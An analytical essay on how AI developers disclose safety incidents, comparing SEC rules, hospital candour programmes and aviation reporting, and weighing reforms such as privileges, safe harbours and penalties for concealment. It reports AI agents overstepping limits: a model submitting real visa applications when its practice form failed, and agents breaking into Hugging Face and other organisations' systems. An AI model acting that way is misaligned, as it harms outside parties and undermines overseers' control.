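The US has no federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI and other developers accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes more internal oversight and independent audits, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Reporting came up the next month, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. None of the applications were processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

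According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. No statute backs the task force's demand. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

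A voluntary federal standard could become binding through California. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of its own reporting duty, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. But its reports might go only to the federal government, in which case California would receive less information than it does under its own rules.

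### What a company must tell investors before selling shares

A company that offers shares to the public has a disclosure duty that does not depend on how an AI incident is defined. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which the SEC requires before such an offering. The form must describe the main risks of investing and any material legal proceedings, including those the company knows government officials are contemplating. Lawyers often argue that an early investigation is not yet a proceeding, but the company may still need to disclose it as a risk.

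Omitting a fact from a registration statement is legally riskier than omitting it from an ordinary announcement. Under the *Macquarie* ruling, investors cannot use the SEC's anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission. But Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement omits a material fact it had to include, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so their lawyers will ask the developer about past incidents. Those questions may bring out facts that the developer's staff had not passed on.

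Facebook, like Unisys after the SolarWinds attack, described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. It told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2019 it paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges over such statements. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over similar wording, even though the harm to Facebook's business was not yet known when the company wrote the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without a ruling. Some other courts are more lenient because they treat a risk warning as a statement about the future.

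Axios reported in October that Anthropic said an FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. "Could" is fair here because the investigation's outcome is unknown, but it would not be a fair way to describe the unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic's models had already gained.

Securities law also leaves a large gap, because it requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. A break-in that is disastrous for a small website may be immaterial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Twenty unprocessed visa applications might also be immaterial, unless they were evidence of a wider problem with control.

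A share offering also limits what a company can say outside its filings. Before it files, it generally cannot make statements that promote the shares, and after filing it must limit most written sales material to the official prospectus. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its filing because the magazine published it shortly before the offering. A lawyer may therefore tell executives to stop giving interviews about an incident, particularly optimistic ones about the company's fix.

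These limits are a poor reason to hide the incident itself. SEC rules protect factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers, and a plain warning to victims does not promote shares. The protection covers a developer's first incident report less clearly than later ones, so a company that already reports incidents regularly would have less to worry about.

Outsiders may not know when these publicity rules begin to affect a company's statements, because the company can send the SEC a confidential draft months before its public filing. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that its planned offering was one reason it kept quiet. The rules would not have prevented OpenAI from calling the police, since a private warning about a dangerous user is not an offer to sell shares.

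## Would legal protection lead to fuller disclosure?

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether candour raises legal costs. After one university health system began admitting its errors and offering to pay for them, its lawsuit rate fell by almost two-thirds. Many US states instead passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, and one large study found that these laws increased lawsuits against some doctors. AI developers might therefore disclose more if legal protection came with other duties, but only preventing their statements from being used as evidence may achieve little.

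### The Michigan hospital programme

Before 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually passed malpractice claims to defence lawyers. In July 2001, it began investigating each claim first. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained its reasoning to the patient and, where necessary, fought the claim in court.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the hospital's claims before and after the change, using 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

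| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that ended in compensation | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. The drop in claims is more impressive than it looks, because the later figure includes cases the hospital opened itself by telling a patient about an error.

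The study had no control group, so it cannot show that candour caused the improvement. Claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years, and a 1994 state law had already limited some damages. Costs were about 39% below the forecasts of the hospital's own actuaries. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a comparison with similar hospitals would be. Several of the researchers worked for the health system.

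Compensated claims fell from about 53 a year to 32, possibly because the hospital injured fewer people or because patients were satisfied with an honest explanation. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could also raise concerns that staff did not disclose every error.

Staff reported 15,186 incidents internally in the 2007 financial year, up from 2,660 in 2001. Reports had already risen sevenfold between 1998 and 2000, so the programme probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But telling patients about errors did not deter staff from reporting them, as a defender of strict confidentiality might have predicted it would.

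Later research used a better design and found smaller benefits. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other results did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

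In an earlier study of the Massachusetts programme, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues found that only 5% of the events it handled led to a claim or lawsuit (*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs*). However, 91% of the events did not qualify for compensation, so many of these patients may have had no strong case to bring.

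Together, these studies suggest that a hospital can admit errors and offer to pay for them without spending more on liability. They do not show that every hospital would save money. They also provide little evidence about disclosure without an offer of payment, as Kachalia and colleagues warned in 2010.

### Why apology laws had a different result

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have apology laws. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that fewer patients would then sue. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested this in the *Stanford Law Review*, using a national insurer's records on 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average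 payment.

The researchers' explanation is that an apology can tell patients something they did not know. Surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already, but a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not suspect a mistake until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence.

An apology can prompt more claims than it prevents, because most injured patients never claim. According to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, the National Audit Office put the share who do in England at only 4%. Suppose that a hospital harms 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would otherwise claim. If candour stops half of those 40 from claiming but leads 3% of the other 960 to claim, it prevents 20 claims and adds about 29.

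Studies of apology laws do not all agree. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu that found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with such laws. Ho and Liu used a federal database that lists only cases in which a practitioner paid, so they could not tell how many patients sued and got nothing.

The Michigan results and the apology-law study can both be right because the two reforms did different things. Michigan investigated, explained and paid, which gave injured patients less reason to sue. An apology law protects the apology but requires none of these steps, so a doctor can say sorry while the hospital's lawyers still refuse to pay.

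For AI developers, the Michigan approach fits intrusions into other companies' systems better than it fits deaths. A developer that notifies a website owner of an intrusion could offer to pay for the clean-up in the same letter. When a family blames a chatbot for a suicide, the developer will often deny causing the death, and its lawyers will not want to offer money. But Michigan also explained its reasons to patients when it denied an error, and a developer could do that without conceding anything.

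Michigan had advantages that a developer may lack. It employed nearly all its doctors and insured itself through its own insurance company, so one organisation could decide to disclose, pay the claim and benefit from any savings. Even among hospitals, adoption has been uneven. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that commitment to these programmes is high but few organisations run them reliably. The US Medicare agency now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme. The UK and Australia have gone further by making candour a legal duty. In the Australian state of Victoria, researchers found that the duty made hospitals' responses more reliable but was hard to apply to complicated cases.

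### How aviation separates learning from blame

When an airliner crashes in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes what it believes was the probable cause. Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation, but the board does not let lawyers represent them in it.

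Victims can still sue and use many of the same facts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) separates the NTSB's report, which contains its conclusions, from a "factual accident report," which contains the results of the investigator's work. The law firm CSH Law advises in *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* that, at most, the factual parts are admissible.

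Lawyers still argue over which parts of an NTSB report count as factual. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in Washington state in which one side argued that the board's factual information was admissible. The judge struck out the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

The separate rules for cockpit recordings could be useful for AI because developers hold similar records of what their agents did. A court can order an unpublished recording released to a party only if that party could not otherwise get a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and can admit it as evidence only under seal.

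Near misses go through a different channel, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes their names. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that the FAA discovers another way.

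In aviation, the EU combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and other organisations must pass reports to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of an event, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*. In return, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) states that authorities should remove identifying details before entering reports in a database, and should not use the reports to assign blame or liability. Employers should not punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

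The EU system is designed for safety specialists, and the public receives only aggregated information. This works tolerably in aviation because independent investigators publish full reports on serious accidents. If legislators adopted only confidential reporting for AI, the public would learn no more than it does under California's incident law.

### Six proposals for AI

Researchers and insurers have proposed several reforms for AI or cybersecurity, and others could be adapted from aviation. Each would change a different part of what a developer discloses.

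| Proposal | Timing | Content | Wording | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-response privilege | Little direct effect | Fuller internal reports, with recommendations | Franker writing among staff | Engineers, insurers and regulators could read the report |
| Safe harbour for reports | Earlier | More about the cause | Less hedging | Regulators |
| Anonymous database | No faster for victims | Near misses and failed safeguards | Standard categories | Other developers and researchers |
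| Independent investigation | Investigators decide when to publish | Investigators choose the questions | Investigators write the report | The public |
| Penalties for concealment | Earlier | Fewer missing facts | Fewer half-truths | Whoever the law entitles to a report |
| Insurance conditions | Set by the policy | Technical findings | Standard forms | Insurers |

### A privilege for incident response

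Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that an incident would trigger, whether or not the company involved a lawyer. It would cover the whole response, including messages between the company's engineers. The company could show its report to an insurer, an auditor or a regulator without waiving the privilege. The underlying facts would stay open to discovery.

One proposal would supplement the privilege with a rule of evidence modelled on Rule 407, because the privilege might not cover a plain fact such as a company's decision to require stronger passwords after a breach. The privilege would protect recommendations that the company had not followed, which Rule 407 does not cover.

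This proposal directly addresses the reason breach lawyers gave for discouraging written reports. It would also let a company choose the best person to lead the response. Companies now have a reason to choose a lawyer even if an engineer would do the job better.

The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, had each proposed a broader privilege that would also cover preventive security work. Schwarcz and colleagues reject this because almost all their interviewees said worries about confidentiality had little effect before a breach. A broad privilege might also encourage companies to hide routine logs and security scans by having consultants produce them.

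The line between prevention and response is much harder to draw for AI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff looked into misbehaving agents and advised that the test could continue. That advice is some of the most useful evidence Hugging Face could have. It might be privileged if the incident had already begun, but if the incident began in July, it would be ordinary business rather than part of the response. A developer's lawyers would therefore argue that the incident started as early as possible.

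Legislators could reduce this problem by making the privilege begin only when the company reports the incident to a regulator. That would leave the June messages unprotected and give the company a reason to report sooner.

How much lawyers would change their habits is also uncertain. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues think breach lawyers worry about litigation more than they should. A lawyer who overestimates the current risk may not trust a new privilege until several courts have upheld it.

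### Safe harbours for reports

A safe harbour protects the act of reporting. Congress has tried this twice for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered companies protection from liability, and from losing legal privilege, if they shared technical details of a threat with the federal government. To qualify, they generally had to remove personal information first and use a specific Department of Homeland Security process. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the same department and offers similar protections.

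A safe harbour for AI could establish that a report is not an admission of fault and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence. California's incident law lacks such a provision. With one, a lawyer could recommend reporting a borderline case within days and describing its likely cause plainly.

Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that the cybersecurity laws do enough. A plaintiff may still be able to get the same information from the company in a different lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer will limit what staff write down. The laws also don't help a company share its findings with an insurer or customer.

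A broader safe harbour could let a careless developer escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it. The protection should therefore cover the report but leave the company liable for what it did. Legislators could also deny protection to reports that are late or knowingly incomplete. Cruise's crash reports would not have qualified, because they omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

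### Anonymous databases

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend that NIST, the US standards agency, set up a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to build a shared database.

The argument for sharing is strong because AI developers have had similar failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test runs and found incidents it had missed. A database could prompt such searches without a public scandal. It could also collect near misses, which current US law doesn't require any company to report and which lawyers have little reason to volunteer.

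Anonymity is much harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, whereas, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A report that agents had taken over a German programming wiki would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news. NIST could remove details or delay publication, but other developers need the details to check for the same fault.

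The records are also sensitive. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, the tools it used, how much autonomy it had and the sequence of steps that led to the failure. A database of working escape methods would be valuable to attackers, and the experts warned that attackers could target the reporting system. They also warned that reports could leak private data.

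NASA's system also accepts reports from individuals, a feature that the proposals for AI could copy. If an engineer could report a near miss without naming the company, the legal department would have no chance to edit the report. Developers' confidentiality rules would have to allow such reports, and an engineer might still fear that colleagues would recognise the event.

### Independent investigation

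Card industry rules already require companies that suffer a payment card breach to accept an outside investigator certified by the industry. The reason, according to Schwarcz and colleagues, is that if a breached company collects the evidence itself, nobody can later recover the data it did not keep or the results of tests it did not run.

An AI version could give a public body the power to investigate any incident above a set severity. The body would choose the dates, questions and witnesses, so OpenAI could not have excluded its safeguards and response the way it did when METR and Redwood visited. The body would also write the report, so the company's choice of words would matter much less.

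Such a body would need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers or hope to. It would also need to keep trade secrets and dangerous hacking techniques confidential. These problems are serious but manageable, since a public body could hire outside researchers under confidentiality rules and leave the dangerous details out of its report.

Choosing the threshold for an investigation is harder. Requiring a death or a billion dollars of damage would have left the investigators with nothing to investigate for most of 2026, while covering every agent that left a message on a website would give them more cases than they could ever finish. A simple factual trigger, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, would at least give the company's lawyers less to dispute. The investigators could then choose which cases deserved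 a full inquiry, as the transportation board often does for smaller accidents.

Trout and colleagues propose a weaker measure, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, modelled on the SEC's cybersecurity rules. It would be cheaper and quicker to introduce, but the developer would still write the account of its own incident. The group includes people from OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every recommendation.

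### Heavier penalties for concealment

Under US law, anyone who knowingly hides or withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. An equivalent law for AI would punish a developer or employee who deleted an agent's logs after an incident, or who altered the model so that investigators could no longer test it.

In the invented example above, silence looks cheaper than full disclosure if the chance of exposure is below about 13%. Adding a $250 million penalty for concealment would raise the cost of exposure from $150 million to $400 million and lower that threshold to 5%. Without the penalty, a safe harbour that cut the cost of disclosure from $20 million to $10 million would lower the threshold to about 7%. Combining the two would lower it to 2.5%.

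| Rule | Cost of disclosure | Cost if silence fails | Silence looks cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | $20m | $150m | 13% |
| Safe harbour | $10m | $150m | 7% |
| Penalty for concealment | $20m | $400m | 5% |
| Both | $10m | $400m | 2.5% |

Unlike the other proposals, penalties take nothing from victims. They also give in-house lawyers a stronger argument against an executive who wants to keep quiet.

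But if the law punishes concealment heavily without requiring developers to look for incidents, their safest course may be to avoid searching old test runs, since they cannot conceal an incident they never found. Anthropic's search, for example, found intrusions that it then had to explain. A penalty for concealment therefore needs to come with a duty for developers to monitor agents and keep their logs. Once its postponed high-risk rules take effect, the EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow attack could last longer than that.

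Very heavy personal penalties could also slow an investigation, because an engineer who fears prison may ask for a private lawyer before answering any question.

### What insurers could require

Insurers could demand more information without waiting for a new law. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. They also want insurers to agree on standard categories for incidents so that companies' reports can be compared.

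Insurers have a financial reason to learn from failures. Trout and colleagues cite a project that pooled records of closed malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices. They credit these practices with helping to reduce deaths sharply and making insurance easier to get.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, since most cyber insurers accepted having almost no written reports. Trout and colleagues also recommend lists of approved response firms, the same arrangement that made investigators in data-breach cases dependent on a few law firms. An AI insurer could make such dependence less likely by choosing the investigators itself instead of letting the law firm recommend them.

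Some of the insurers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed were interested in requiring reports, but said it would depend on their market power and on what their competitors did. An insurer that acts alone may lose customers to one that doesn't require reports. The proposed privilege would help, since an insurer could then demand a report without creating evidence against its customer.

Insurance also has less influence over the companies that matter most, because a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for most incidents itself. Trout and colleagues expect that the largest risks will need special arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Such an insurer would have good reason to share lessons among its members but no obvious reason to publish them.

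### What would victims lose?

A privilege or safe harbour can deprive an injured person of the document that best explains why they were hurt. It may also help careless companies more than careful ones, because careless companies have more to hide. If the protection were designed without accounting for these problems, victims would bear the consequences of disclosure instead of developers.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose collecting evidence separately from the investigation. Automatic tools would preserve server logs, copies of disks and other digital records, which the company would hand over in discovery. Because plaintiffs' lawyers and regulators may not be able to interpret raw data, software suppliers could also be required to provide tools that turn it into a readable report. One investigator showed the researchers a tool that already did this for hacked email accounts.

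This approach suits AI agents because they leave detailed records. Researchers at METR and Redwood reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did from transcripts and messages. But the work required specialists and a lot of AI use, which OpenAI provided for free. The owner of a small wiki could not afford such an analysis, so a fair rule might make the developer pay for a neutral one.

Logs also cannot show what a manager knew or why a test continued, so victims would still need to question employees and obtain their ordinary messages from before the incident. For material that the law does protect, the cockpit-recording rule is a useful model. A judge could release part of a privileged report under strict conditions if the victim could not get a fair trial without it. Lawyers would rightly object that this exception makes the privilege less certain, but aviation has operated with it for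 decades.

To avoid rewarding carelessness, legislators could borrow the EU's exclusions for wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk. A developer that switched off its monitoring to save money would then lose its protection. Legislators would need to define "serious disregard" carefully, because plaintiffs would accuse almost every developer of it.

How much victims lose also depends on what the company would have written without the protection. If its lawyers would have prevented any report, as many data-breach lawyers do, victims lose nothing from a privileged report, and it may help engineers prevent the next incident. If the company would have produced a full report anyway, the privilege only takes evidence away from victims. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in without this protection, so a new privilege should not apply retroactively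 to material of that kind.
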